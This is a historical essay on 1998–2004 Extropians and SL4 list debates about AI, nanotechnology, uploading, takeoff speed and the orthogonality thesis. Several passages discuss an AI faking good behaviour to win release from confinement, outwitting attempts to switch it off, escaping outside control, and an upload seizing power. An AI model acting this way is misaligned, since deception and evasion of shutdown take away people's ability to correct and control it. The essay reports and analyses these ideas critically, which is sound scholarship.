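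Yudkowsky's urgency makes more sense if waiting would not make AI any safer. In an October 1999 summary, Xiaoguang Li attributed a similar view to him. Li understood him to believe that nanowar was virtually certain, and that even if humanity survived it, Powers descended from humans would be no more likely to be benevolent than Powers designed from scratch. But that comparison doesn't settle whether a designer with twenty years would do better than one with five. Yudkowsky later stopped recommending rushing to build AI, after becoming much more worried about what an AI might do.

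### Bostrom's argument about the order

The satirical forum post also quotes a calmer version of the argument, from Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks. Bostrom gave no dates and did not describe nanowar as nearly certain. He argued that people would eventually have to face the dangers of superintelligence, whichever technology came first. If superintelligence came first, it could advise on policy and speed up the development of nanotechnology, shortening the period of vulnerability before a shield was ready. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence.

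Suppose human engineers would need five years to build a shield after the first dangerous replicator appeared. An AI that made all engineering ten times faster would cut this to six months. It would also speed up the attackers if they had access to it, so the benefit is greatest when the AI or its owners can keep others from using the same abilities.

Bostrom's comparison leaves out what people could do with the extra time. Twenty more years of research on AI goals might make AI safer, even if nanotechnology itself does not. But if nanotechnology supplied enough computing power for the brute-force methods in Yudkowsky's plan, it could make AI more dangerous, which would strengthen the case for building AI first.

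The argument applies a policy that Bostrom called differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding protective ones so that they arrive in a safer order. Getting AI before assemblers does not necessarily require rushing AI, because slowing work on assemblers could produce the same order, and Bostrom wanted controls on them. Yudkowsky had little faith in slowing any technology, so for him changing the order meant building AI faster. Bostrom also called early superintelligence desirable, but someone who accepts his comparison can still want its builders to take their time.

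The satirical post credits similar arguments to the futurist Ray Kurzweil and to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who proposed an "AGI Nanny" to guide humanity through dangerous technologies. It then takes the reasoning to an absurd conclusion, claiming that if 10⁵² future lives are at stake, even a 10⁻⁴⁰ probability of saving them is worth a trillion lives. At $3,000 a life, people should therefore spend $3 quadrillion on friendly AI. This is a fair attack on arguments that multiply enormous stakes by tiny invented probabilities. Yudkowsky's argument didn't rely on tiny probabilities, because he thought that the danger was large and that his project had a real chance, but it did depend on those estimates being roughly right.

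### An illustrative model

A simple model illustrates how much depends on them. Its numbers are made up, and it is not taken from any of these writers. Let n be the chance of surviving nanotechnology without AI, m the chance of surviving it with a friendly AI, and a the chance that the AI is friendly. In the model, an unfriendly AI always causes extinction.

People who wait have to survive nanotechnology and then build a friendly AI, so their chance of survival is n × a(unhurried). People who rush have to get the AI right early, and the AI then has to protect them, so their chance is a(rushed) × m. Rushing is the better choice when

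a(rushed) × m > n × a(unhurried)

With m = 0.95 and a(unhurried) = 0.5, waiting gives a 15 percent chance of survival if n = 0.3, and rushing is better whenever a(rushed) is above about 0.16. A hasty project with a one-in-five chance of producing a friendly AI would then be worth attempting. If n = 0.9, waiting gives a 45 percent chance of survival, and the threshold rises to about 0.47. The same project would then be a mistake, because it would cut the chance of survival to 19 percent.

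If hurrying doesn't affect whether the AI is friendly, a is the same on both sides and cancels out. Rushing is then better whenever m is greater than n, even if a friendly AI is very unlikely, so it matters a great deal whether extra time would make AI safer. If Fabulich was right that dangerous nanotechnology needs AI, people face it only after they have built an AI, whether they hurry or not. In that case m applies to both sides, and rushing is better only if a rushed AI is more likely to be friendly than an unhurried one, which is hard to believe.

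The model assumes that rushing gets AI built before nanotechnology. If rushing might fail, but failure would leave people no worse off than waiting, the benefit shrinks but the threshold stays the same. But a failed rush could leave them worse off, for example by spreading unsafe AI programs that others then finish.

Yudkowsky warned in his plan that this kind of calculation is the wrong way to make the decision if its result is sensitive to minor changes in one's picture of reality. The difference between 0.3 and 0.9 is not minor, but nobody on the list had evidence that could rule out either value.

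## Uploaded humans or designed AI first

Some Extropians were as sure as Yudkowsky that superintelligence was coming, but they wanted the first one to be a human mind that had moved into a computer and improved itself, not his seed AI. An upload would start with human values, which nobody knew how to program, and the person who uploaded would keep control instead of hoping that a machine turned out to be kind. List members called the broader approach of making people smarter "intelligence amplification", or IA, and contrasted it with AI.

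Vinge's 1993 paper, *Technological Singularity*, included very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect, among the possible routes to superhuman intelligence. In 1994, Hanson wrote the most detailed early account of uploading in these circles.

### Hanson's economics of copying

In *If Uploads Come First*, an essay for the magazine *Extropy*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if people learned to copy brains before they learned to design minds. After nine years in AI research, he suspected that designing a mind from scratch was one of the hardest tasks people could attempt. Computers might match the brain's raw power long before anyone could write software as intelligent as a person. Uploading would avoid this problem, much as a programmer can move an old program to a new machine without knowing how the program works.

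Without human-level AI, human labour would still be valuable, so an upload who could work would be worth a lot of money. Hanson's example was an uploaded contract lawyer who is offered money for a copy of herself. The copy would own nothing, but she could earn a lawyer's wage immediately, with no childhood or law school to pay for. The original might agree if she thought the copy's life would be worth living. If wages were high enough, the copy could borrow the price of her brain and body and repay it from her earnings.

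Such a lawyer would keep making copies until wages fell to the lowest income she would accept. If, to use invented numbers, lawyers earned $100,000 a year and $10,000 would cover a copy's hardware, her loan and a tolerable life, copies would appear until the wage was close to $10,000. Lawyers who needed more would have to find other work. Most uploads might refuse to live like that, but a few who accepted would be enough to push wages down that far, unless they could all agree to keep wages up. Hanson expected a large fraction of all contract lawyers to be copies of one person.

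He thought humans would keep some jobs longer than others. Early uploads would lack ordinary bodies, so janitors would be safer than programmers, and many copies of the same person might think too much alike for creative work.

Hanson expected total wealth to rise while wages fell. Ordinary people could therefore get richer without working if they owned enough other assets, including shares in the firms that lent to uploads. He advised readers to diversify. If voters demanded protection, he wanted governments to tax uploads and compensate the losers rather than ban copying. He conceded in a footnote that such a tax, counted per copy, would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. The scheme does little for people who own nothing but their ability to work unless governments compensate them, and Hanson admitted that political systems often fail to find such deals.

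Hanson gave good reasons to think that a competitive society of uploads would not keep all the human values it began with, which weakens the case for favouring uploads because of those values. Copying would be so fast that the population's values could evolve within years. Uploads who worked for the least and valued life even when it was hard would soon outnumber the rest, and lenders would speed up the change by looking for people with "the most extreme and pliable values". Uploads would give up pleasures that did not pay, and would come to see the end of a failed copy as little worse than being too drunk to remember a party. Hanson still favoured the change, but Bostrom later counted a similar process, his evolutionary "whimper", as an existential risk.

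Hanson also argued against delaying uploading. If politicians held it back, computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so the first uploads would run faster and cost less to copy. Billions of copies of a few dozen people might then take almost all the jobs. He thought delaying assemblers, by contrast, would probably make their arrival less sudden, because ordinary manufacturing would have more time to catch up, although "design ahead" could cancel this effect.

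Hanson was not very worried that uploads would seize power. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight, he wrote, but they don't because they have tall friends and know that blond people might be the next victims. He therefore wanted uploads to live and work among ordinary people, and warned against banishing them or treating them as property. But a million copies of one person share the same memories, so they might organise a massacre more easily than short people, who are mostly strangers to one another. Hanson expected some copy families to be very loyal.

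Hanson treated nanotechnology in the essay mainly as a source of better hardware. He calculated that, with the nanomechanical computers in Drexler's *Nanosystems*, a human-shaped body 7 millimetres tall could carry its own brain, move about 260 times faster than a person and run on about 16 watts. His argument about wages requires only some way of scanning a brain and any computers powerful enough to run it. Five years later, a central issue on the list was whether anyone could scan a brain without nanotechnology.

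### Uploading everyone at once

Den Otter cared less about wages than about who would become a Power first. On 25 March 1999, Michael Lorrey, another list member, pointed out that if even one Power was an unacceptable threat to everyone else, nobody could ever upload, because somebody had to be first. Den Otter answered that a small group could pool its money and talent and "transcend" at the same time, giving each member an equal chance. An earlier message on the list had proposed a similar "Singularity Club".

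Lorrey preferred to screen the candidates with lie detectors and have them swear something like an oath of office. Den Otter thought this would catch only the bad liars, and that the rich and powerful would refuse to take part. He added that even the most benevolent person might become a genocidal Power, since nobody could predict how a mind's ethics would change. This is a strong objection to Lorrey's plan, but it also undermines the main reason for preferring uploads. If ethics can change that much, starting with human values offers little protection, and den Otter's group would have to rely on its members keeping one another in check.

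He repeated the proposal on 22 July and called Yudkowsky's approach reckless. The next day Paul Hughes (1999) agreed with him in a message titled *IA vs. AI was*. Hughes had long promoted IA and felt he was in a minority. He wrote that the issue had alienated him from the transhumanist movement more than anything else, because most members admired AI researchers such as Moravec and Minsky, and he doubted that many of these researchers had people's best interests in mind.

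On 1 August, den Otter explained that the project would test the uploading procedure on animals, then on people who did not grasp its full potential, perhaps keen computer gamers. Once the tests had succeeded, the main group would upload together. Each member could then experiment on slowed-down copies of himself, delete or absorb the copies, and adopt the improvements that worked. Den Otter suggested that the project might remove the copies' free will. Yudkowsky asked whether the copies would mind being killed. The proposal illustrates how little an upload's human origin would guarantee about how it treated others, since den Otter was already planning to use gamers and copies of himself as test subjects.

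The hardest part was keeping the group's members equal. Den Otter said there might be 6, 600 or 6,000 of them. He thought AIs without consciousness might keep them equal for a while, but admitted that each upload would eventually act in its own interest unless they chose to merge. A small advantage could grow quickly once uploads started improving themselves, so starting at the same time might only delay a struggle for power.

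### The argument about dates

Yudkowsky thought the plan would take far too long. On 23 July he gave dates that assumed the current rate of progress: nanotechnology in 2015, superhuman AI in 2020, uploading in 2040, and uploading for the average person in 2060. For everybody to upload together, den Otter would have to prevent nanowar for 45 years, stop Yudkowsky from writing an AI for 40, and keep dictators and other list members from uploading themselves for 20.

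Den Otter replied the next day that he needed 25 years, not 45, because only the first wave had to upload together. He would then have to hold back AI for 20 years, which he thought very hard but possible. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky's plan left five years between nanotechnology and AI, which was plenty of time for a war. He thought people could flee or even fight nanotechnology, but not a superhuman AI.

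Yudkowsky said that his 2040 date came from a paper by Merkle on analysing the structure of the brain. He had also written that almost everything Drexler described would arrive within a year of the first assembler. On 5 August, den Otter asked how both could be true. He noted that Merkle's paper covered only conventional technology, not nanotechnology. If nanotechnology arrived in 2015 and was as powerful as Yudkowsky believed, it could bring uploading forward to about 2020, the same year as AI.

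In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, Yudkowsky (1999) replied that afternoon and conceded a good deal. On looking at Merkle's paper again, he found that it proposed making a detailed wiring diagram of a brain from thin sections over three years. He thought this would help AI researchers but would not preserve a mind. He still remembered an estimate of 2040 for uploading without nanotechnology but could not say where it came from.

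He then gave a second set of forecasts, which started from the arrival of nanotechnology:

| Development | Time after nanotechnology |
|---|---|
| Military replicators | 3 months |
| Spaceships | 6 months |
| Active shields against grey goo | 1 year |
| A working lunar colony | 2 years |
| Uploading | 4 years |
| Uploading at the local supermarket | about 6 years |

If nanotechnology came in 2015, uploading would follow in 2019 by these figures, a year before Yudkowsky's date for AI. The estimated wait between nanotechnology and the first upload had shrunk from 25 years to four, and the average person's wait from 45 years to about six. But military replicators would still exist for three years and nine months before the first upload, and he still did not believe in a shield against them.

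Den Otter expected people to escape into space during that time. Yudkowsky thought that if a company such as Zyvex built an assembler, the US government would probably confiscate it. The result would be a dictatorship or a nanowar, and he could not see who would build the lunar colonies. His timetable for spaceships shows only what engineers could do if a war or a military monopoly did not stop them.

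Despite their tone, the two men now agreed that nanotechnology would make uploading possible much sooner, so the question was whether uploading could be done in time without it. If it could not, anyone who wanted a human mind to come first would have to wait for assemblers and then survive them. AI programmers did not need assemblers, and Yudkowsky still hoped to speed up their work. He described den Otter's request as trying to beat a 2015 deadline with 2040 technology.

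An AI project would also be easier to hide than an uploading project. Yudkowsky thought that programmers could at least try to run an AI on home computers over encrypted connections, whereas uploading required either nanotechnology or a laboratory too large to conceal. Being easier to hide would help an AI project evade a ban, but it would also make a careless one harder to stop.

None of this rules out milder forms of IA. Den Otter used "uploading technology" to mean every kind of brain implant and enhancement, and agreed with Brown that people should move into computers gradually. Yudkowsky said he was "real big on IA" and objected only to making AI wait for uploading. He wanted smarter people because he expected them to help build AI. Brain implants might not need assemblers, but if they only produced better AI programmers, they would not put a human mind ahead of AI.

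### Which mind would be safer

Yudkowsky did not accept that uploads would be safer even if they could arrive in time. On 28 July, he wrote that he would rather trust an AI than an upload or himself. He thought an upload who upgraded would run a much higher risk of going insane, because the human mind had not evolved to survive changes to its own architecture. In a later exchange with den Otter, he argued that gradual change would give a person time to replace old parts of the personality, but several sudden changes might destroy it.

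Yudkowsky also called the first uploads "suicide volunteers", because he did not think anyone could make a faithful upload without the help of a superhuman mind. If that is right, uploading cannot safely come before superintelligence. Den Otter replied that if uploading worked on a dog, a dolphin and a monkey, it would probably work on a human. Neither had any evidence about uploading, and Yudkowsky admitted that he might be wrong. He was happy for uploading to come after AI, and in August he imagined an AI that would take the planet apart and upload the population.

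Yudkowsky used rough probabilities to argue that AI was ten times the better bet. He gave den Otter at most a 1 percent chance of being among the first six people to upload, and put the chance that AIs would be benevolent at 10 percent on an extremely pessimistic view. But this compared one man's chance of getting a place with everybody's chance of surviving. A larger first wave would raise the 1 percent, and people left out of it might still live if the first uploads were kind. Den Otter's own estimate, which was no better founded, was better than 10 percent for everyone and up to 50 percent for the participants.

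A deeper disagreement was about whether starting values would last. In March, Yudkowsky had argued that if AI Powers were hostile, human ones would almost certainly be hostile too. In that case, he argued, only the first person to become a Power would survive, so everyone would try to sabotage everyone else, a situation he called a "snake-pit". Another message from that discussion, apparently also his, suggests that sufficiently advanced minds would reach the same truth whatever ideas they started with, and that the main worry was an early, less intelligent superhuman running amok. An upload's human values give it no lasting advantage if advanced minds do converge in this way. Otherwise, starting values are extremely important, and a decent person might be much safer than a badly designed AI.

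More joined the discussion on 28 July. He favoured augmenting people because he did not want something better to replace him. "I want to *become* something better," he wrote. But he rejected den Otter's assumption that superintelligences would see other minds as rivals. He compared them to rich countries, which he thought would gain from a more prosperous Africa because it would produce more ideas, goods and services. Den Otter replied that once a mind had enough power, it would lose more from competition than it gained. Hanson's essay suggests another problem with More's argument. Trade with uploads would increase total wealth, but people with only their labour to sell could still lose most of their income.

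### Take-over by a single upload

In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom argued for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology. He allowed that the order might be different for someone who thought it important to reach superintelligence through uploading, because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier. Den Otter and Yudkowsky had argued about the same trade-off. Bostrom did not say that uploads would be safer.

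In the same paper, Bostrom listed "take-over by a transcending upload" as a way for humanity to lose most of its future. Someone could make an upload smarter by running it faster, giving it more computing power or streamlining its design. Past a certain point, the upload might set off an intelligence explosion by improving itself. If this happened suddenly, one upload could become superhuman while everyone else stayed roughly human. It could invent new technologies, perfect nanotechnological designs and stop anyone else from uploading. The world would then reflect one selfish person's preferences. He called such outcomes "shrieks", in which some advanced form of life survives but achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable.

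Hanson had described an economy full of competing uploads, while Bostrom feared a single ruler. The difference depends largely on how easily an upload could improve its own mind. Hanson assumed that people would copy brains because they did not understand them, so uploads could run faster and multiply but could not easily redesign themselves. He expected the upload era to end when people understood minds well enough to redesign them. Bostrom's runaway upload requires people to gain that understanding early, or the upload to gain it after running at high speed for a while.

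Nanotechnology also makes the takeover easier. If uploading depends on assemblers, they will already exist when the first upload starts running. The upload would not need to persuade anyone to build the first assembler, and Drexler's argument about design ahead would apply to a mind that could do years of design work in days. Waiting for nanotechnology in order to get a safer superintelligence may therefore also give the first upload the means to rule.

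Bostrom returned to the subject in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he called uploading "whole brain emulation". He thought it had some advantages over designed AI, since emulations might inherit human motives and people would understand their abilities better. But research on copying brains might first produce an AI that used some of the brain's methods without copying any person's values, and he thought this could be more dangerous than either emulation or designed AI. Even if emulation succeeded, somebody would probably later build AI, so humanity would have to survive two transitions. Emulated researchers might be better prepared for the second, but only if they came out of the first with good values and enough time.

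By the 2026 reunion that Mindplex reported, More and Yudkowsky had roughly swapped positions. More had earlier preferred augmented people to independent superintelligences, and Yudkowsky had trusted an AI more than himself, but now More was defending advanced AI against Yudkowsky.

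## What the Extropians and SL4 lists argued about AI

In their exchange about uploading, den Otter and Yudkowsky both assumed that the first superintelligence would quickly surpass everyone else. Other Extropians doubted this. List members also disagreed about whether a superintelligence would be moral, and whether people could keep one confined and only ask it questions.

### How fast AI would improve

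In September 1998, Hanson tried to get the Extropians list to examine Vinge's idea of the Singularity, and he later put 15 of the posts online. He thought such discussions kept failing because many people expected big, fast change but few agreed on what it would be or why. He hoped focusing on one person's claims would help.

Vinge had argued that computers can run simulations faster than brains can, and that the resulting speedup might look almost vertical to humans. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up in step with processors. He objected that over the last hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, progress had sped up greatly while brains ran at the same speed. He added that computers had since become far faster without much effect on the rate of progress.

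In *Singularity*, Finney (1998) replied that computers might still be too small a part of the world's brainpower to make a difference. He said that if they kept improving, they would have more brainpower than all humans combined within a few decades. If their problem-solving methods were also as good as ours, the world's ability to solve problems might grow as fast as computers improved. Hanson answered that even this might mean a doubling only every two years. An economy growing at that rate would expand by about 41 percent a year and be 32 times as large after a decade, but rivals and governments would have years to react instead of hours.

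Hanson said the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth was in an essay by Yudkowsky, *Staring into the Singularity*. Suppose computer speeds double every two years, and that computers as capable as human researchers take over the work of improving them. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on:

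2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

On paper, computing power becomes infinite after four years.

Hanson objected that research had not behaved like this. The world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the doubling time for computers, and he did not expect that doubling the number of hardware researchers next year would halve it. But his evidence was about adding researchers, while Yudkowsky's argument was about researchers who think faster. Two people may duplicate each other's work, whereas one person who thinks twice as fast finishes the thinking in half the time. The fast thinker still has to wait for a factory to make the new chips, so the speedup depends largely on how much of the work is thinking. If each doubling took 90 percent as long as the one before, instead of half as long, the four years would become twenty.

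If the doubling time stayed constant, growth would be exponential and never explode. Damien Sullivan, another list member, saw no reason to expect anything faster. He pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, so the loop Yudkowsky described had been running for years.

Yudkowsky conceded that his scenario was an illustration and not a plausible forecast. He relied more on machines becoming cleverer as well as faster, and on quantum computers and nanotechnology. He claimed that with the computing power of one human brain and "the assistance of a Manhattan Project", he could have an AI of transhuman ability running within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. That last step, the most sudden part of his forecast, depended on nanotechnology, because he based it on what he called an amateur's grasp of fast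 hardware and on Drexler's assurance that such hardware was possible.

Yudkowsky was more specific on 30 August 1999, when Leitl warned that people would have to cross "a sea of turmoil" to reach the Singularity. Yudkowsky disagreed and wrote, meaning it as good news, that "the whole thing will be over before anyone has time to panic", given a worldwide computer network, some open-source seed AI code and a Zyvex laboratory left on the internet with poor security.

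Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff from a soft one and said there were many ways to get either. He thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff in "fine-grained" distributed systems, which are networks of many small parts. The second most likely was that there would be no Singularity, because programmers would never learn to manage complexity. He ranked intelligence amplification third, tied with "Metaman", a gentle scenario in which society and its machines gradually become something like a single organism.

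Vinge's first choice shows that a fast takeoff need not put one project far ahead, since intelligence that exploded across a whole network might have no single owner. Conversely, a company could come to dominate the world slowly. The September posts were mostly about speed. The idea of a single winner came up when Yudkowsky boasted about a Manhattan Project, and when Mitchell Porter jokingly settled the open questions by flipping a coin and announced that Bostrom's "singleton thesis" was correct.

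Hanson eventually gave up, concluding that by "Singularity" Vinge meant little more than that big changes would follow the creation of superhumans, and that Vinge would not defend his views on timing. He compared Vinge to Drexler, who he said had dramatic private opinions about how quickly nanotechnology would change the world but had never defended them in public. The comparison was a little unfair, since Drexler had argued in *Engines of Creation* that the change would be sudden because people would design devices before they had the tools to build them.

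The argument over how quickly AI would move beyond human level was never settled. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky allowed that a seed AI might get stuck at about human level, as EURISKO had stalled because it could not program itself for new subjects. He thought this would be the last bottleneck but called that "just a guess". Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take "days rather than years". In 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson resumed the dispute in a long exchange of blog posts, including "Total Nano Domination" and "Singletons Rule OK". Hanson still expected growth to stay spread across an economy that shares its inventions, while Yudkowsky still thought one self-improving AI could outpace everyone else.

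### Whether intelligence brings good morals

The speed of a takeoff matters less if any sufficiently intelligent mind will be good. Yudkowsky came close to this view on 4 December 1998, when he argued that no human knew what was objectively moral, and that people should leave such questions to superintelligences instead of imposing their own guesses. If it really was right for humans to survive, he argued, the superintelligences would see that and act on it. He admitted that "we have a REAL problem" if they were not bound by morality, but he saw no way to find out except by trying.

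Bostrom thought people already knew some moral truths, such as that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. He also thought people should postpone the Singularity by a year if doing so would greatly improve everyone's chance of surviving it. Yudkowsky replied that 150,000 people died every day, and that the longer the Singularity took, the likelier humanity was to destroy itself. His figure comes to about 55 million deaths a year, or a little under one percent of the people then alive. For those people alone, a year's delay would therefore be worthwhile if it raised their chance of survival by one percentage point and did not add as much danger from nanowar or something else.

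Bostrom's main objection was that knowing what is good does not make anyone want to do it. Some very intelligent people are wicked, and he saw no reason why this should become impossible above some level of intelligence. He wanted programmers to give superintelligences strong moral drives, including a high value on human survival.

On 6 December, Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". Programmers would have to define "human", for example, and might get it wrong. An AI with too rigid a definition might keep people alive for ever but forbid them to upload or even relieve their boredom. The science-fiction writer Jack Williamson had imagined something similar in a 1947 story about machines that must guard people from harm and lobotomise those who resist. Yudkowsky wanted to program an AI to look for correct answers, whatever they turned out to be, in the hope that it would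 correct its builders' mistakes instead of amplifying them. He even thought it would be immoral to make sure the AI was kind to humans.

The idea of asking a superintelligence about ethics was older than the list. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser's timeline on LessWrong, traces it to a 1982 paper by Good.

Brown supported Yudkowsky and told the others to "trust the programmers on programming questions". He argued that a seed AI would contain at least several hundred thousand lines of self-rewriting code, and that people could not write even simple programs without bugs. In his view, a fixed set of moral rules would eventually break or the AI would get around it, and rules that changed along with the AI would change unpredictably. A clever AI might also notice and object to people's attempts to control its mind.

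Brown gave good reasons to doubt that anyone can program the right values. But programmers would also have to write the instruction to seek correct answers, and it would be just as prone to bugs. Neither Brown nor Yudkowsky showed that an AI that found the correct answers would act on them.

Bostrom (1998) answered on 7 December that a superintelligence could work out what people meant by words like "good", but its builders would have to make it want to be good in that sense. They could also add safeguards, such as a clause letting humans and their descendants overrule other laws by democratic vote. When Yudkowsky asked what would happen if they got it wrong, Bostrom replied, "Then possibly we're fucked." He added that sparing humans was sensible moral insurance even for someone who doubted their value, because the universe had plenty of resources and killing them by mistake would be a terrible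 crime. He supposed that he and Yudkowsky would have to agree to disagree.

Zenarchy (1998), another list member, asked why people would rush to build a superintelligence they could not control. Yudkowsky replied the next day that the Singularity was a "gigantic tidal wave" that would not change course to suit people's wishes. In February 1999, he went further and wrote that goals were "entirely unnecessary", which was why the superintelligences he imagined paid little attention to their initial goals. If that were true, the builders' choice of values would hardly matter.

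In March, Brown argued that a seed AI would quickly move beyond nanotechnology to something more exotic and would not care about its supply of atoms. Bostrom asked why it wouldn't, and wrote on 27 March that if the AI were even slightly better off with our atoms than without them, we could all be dead unless people had made sure it was ethical. Yudkowsky, who had once wanted to leave this kind of AI alone but later came to fear it, used much the same argument against More in 2026.

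The list did not settle the dispute, but Bostrom's side of it became the standard view in AI risk. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) named it the orthogonality thesis, which holds, with some caveats, that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, not how likely builders are to make a dangerous one. Old list members still argue about what AIs will want. In November 2025 Keith Henson sent the successor lists a new essay by Drexler, *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, and asked what might go wrong if an AI were given a few human motives, such as wanting the good opinion of others.

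### The first paperclips

The paperclip maximiser illustrates the orthogonality thesis because it is extremely intelligent but has a worthless goal. The earliest known public example is in Yudkowsky's message to the Extropians list on 11 March 2003, which mentions an intelligence devoted to making "an infinite number of paperclips". He did not introduce it as a new idea. Bostrom used the example in *Ethical Issues*, which he presented at a conference in Baden-Baden that began on 28 July. He put the paper on his website within days of the conference's end.

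Yudkowsky therefore used the example in public four to five months before Bostrom. But Bostrom must have written his paper some time before the conference, and he credited nobody for the example, so the dates do not show who thought of it first. Yudkowsky believes he wrote an even earlier message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it. One version of LessWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer* page traced the example to conversations between the two men in about 2003, and another credits Yudkowsky on the Extropians list.

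Bostrom and Yudkowsky may have thought of the paperclip maximizer separately, because they used it to make different points. In Bostrom's version, well-meaning programmers give the AI the wrong goal. Yudkowsky later explained that in his version the builders intend some other goal, and the AI ends up with the goal of making tiny molecular shapes that happen to look like paperclips. Careful instructions might prevent Bostrom's disaster but not Yudkowsky's. The idea of a superintelligence with a pointless goal is older than either version, and Muehlhauser found an example in a 1970 paper by Good.

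The paperclip example had reached SL4 by 15 February 2004, when Yudkowsky and Henson argued about it. Henson suggested that an AI might start to think about what paperclips were for. It might switch from metal to plastic, then make report covers, which hold papers together better, and finally abandon paper for magnetic media. Yudkowsky asked why any of that would matter to a mind that only wanted paperclips. It would keep learning, but only about how to get more of them. Henson was imagining an AI that wanted paperclips for the reasons a person does. Five years earlier, Yudkowsky himself had expected advanced minds to pay little attention to the goals they started with.

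### Keeping a superintelligence confined

If nobody can be sure of an AI's values, an obvious precaution is to isolate it and let it only answer questions. People could then use its advice to cure diseases or design an active shield, and switch it off if something seemed wrong.

In a 1966 passage quoted in Muehlhauser's timeline, a writer named Cade described a difficulty with using a machine as an adviser. A government that limited the information it gave the machine would get worse advice, but one that set no limits would in effect hand the country over to the machine's judgement. Isolation raises the same problem for the machine's output, since advice is useful only if people act on it. Someone who asks a superintelligence to design an assembler, and then builds it without fully understanding it, has let the machine affect the world.

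Good argued in 1970 that people could not count on switching off a superintelligence, because it would outwit them. Vinge made a similar argument about physical confinement in 1993. Drexler's estimate of machine speed strengthens their case, since a human guard would have to keep up with a mind that thinks about a million times faster.

Replying to Brown on 9 December, Hanson (1998) suggested a different use for confinement. People would create many AIs in contained environments, watch how they treated each other, and repeatedly select the ones that behaved morally. Once the AIs' good behaviour seemed stable, people could release them. Nobody would have to write a moral code, and people could make some mistakes before the AIs reached the outside world.

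Hanson saw a weakness in his own plan, which was that the AIs would face new evolutionary pressures after their release. He thought they would stay moral only in a world full of other moral creatures who rewarded them for it. An AI might also behave well only because it wants to be released. Thomas J. Ryan had already imagined this sort of deception in his 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P-1*, in which a program fakes its own death to gather power in secret. Hanson's method is therefore most useful for AIs that are not yet clever enough to know they are being tested.

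Yudkowsky's 2002 role-play experiments drew attention to the human guard as the weak point, although people playing parts cannot show what a real superintelligence would do. Good had concluded that people should concentrate on a superintelligence's motives because they could not rely on switching it off, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky had failed to settle the question of its motives. Confinement might give people time to study those motives, but they would still have to decide at some point whether to trust the AI.

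### SL4 and its narrower audience

Yudkowsky opened the SL4 list in February 2000. A former member recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that Yudkowsky thought most people could not think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" above what they already knew. He wanted SL4 to be for people who could discuss the most startling ideas without first having to get over the shock.

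In October 2000, Yudkowsky explained that a person's level on his scale was supposed to depend on what they could take in stride, not on what they knew about. Someone at level two could think about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair". He placed New Age believers at about minus three because pyramids still impressed them. But most people had started using the levels to describe what fascinated them, and he accepted that he should probably revise his document.

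In *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, the Foresight Institute, which listed Yudkowsky as a senior associate, recommended the scale as a key tool of "memetic engineering", the deliberate spreading of ideas. It suggested that careful wording could move people up the scale, whereas the SL4 list was for people who had already moved up.

People had to subscribe to SL4 before they could post, and moderators could end a discussion that had gone on too long or strayed from the subject. The list stayed small: its archive holds about 21,000 messages, less than a tenth as many as the archives of the Extropians list and its successor.

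SL4's narrower audience could skip the introductory arguments. On the Extropians list in 1998, Zenarchy had asked why anyone would build a superintelligence. In the SL4 exchange about paperclips, Henson and Yudkowsky were discussing how copies of a friendly AI in different galaxies could stay coordinated. Henson imagined two copies, millions of light years apart, steering their galaxies to avoid a collision and both dodging the same way, like people on a pavement. Yudkowsky suggested that each copy keep an identical "reference mind" and give it only the information that both copies had. The two reference minds would then reach the same plan without exchanging a message.

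This made it possible to work on the design of an AI's goals in more detail. But being able to hear an idea calmly is no evidence that it is true, and a list for people who already took the Singularity seriously would tend to attract fewer doubters. In 1998, Hanson had questioned whether growth would explode at all. Someone who raised his objections on SL4 could easily have seemed unready for the list, even if the objections were right.

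### What the archives can show about influence

Dated messages and their replies prove that an idea was public by a certain day and that somebody had read it. In December 1998, Yudkowsky quoted Bostrom's distinction between knowing what is good and wanting to do it, so he had met the argument years before he accepted something like it. The archive doesn't show that Bostrom persuaded him, since he might have reached the same conclusion through his own work on AI design, a book or a private conversation.

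People who only read the lists left no record, although some of them may have learned a lot. Public selections of posts also reflect the interests of whoever made them. Hanson, who chose the 15 posts on Vinge, was one of the main participants in the argument.

Muehlhauser wrote that members of the Extropians list proposed important new ideas in hundreds of discussions, and that Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Goertzel and others later developed these ideas in their public writings. He may be right, but his timeline stops in 1993, so it cannot show this. It does show that Good, Vinge and several novelists had already published many of the basic arguments, so the first person to post an idea on the list was not necessarily the first to have it. In his December 1998 reply to Yudkowsky, Bostrom said he hoped to write a paper over the Christmas holiday on controlling a superintelligence. He was clearly working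 on the problem by then, but the message does not show whether he found it on the list or brought it there.

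## How AI changed from protector to threat

Yudkowsky's change of mind is the easiest to follow, because he posted often and usually gave his reasons. In October 1999 he imagined a machine that escaped from outside control, built an assembler and transformed the planet in one afternoon, and he presented this as the outcome to hope for. By 2008 he was describing much the same events as a way humanity could go extinct.

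### The hopeful script

The hopeful version dates from 18 October 1999, when *The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999) gave a "hoped-for timeline" for the arrival of superintelligence. Yudkowsky signed the message and defended it against objections the same evening.

The script was written nine months before Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, and little happens in it until 2007. By then, the institute has persuaded people to donate the world's spare computing power to a charity on the eighth of every month. It asks for the January 2008 donation and announces that it is testing an AI, in a jargon-filled press release that avoids the word "Singularity". A fictional protest group objects, as it always does, and the press takes little notice.

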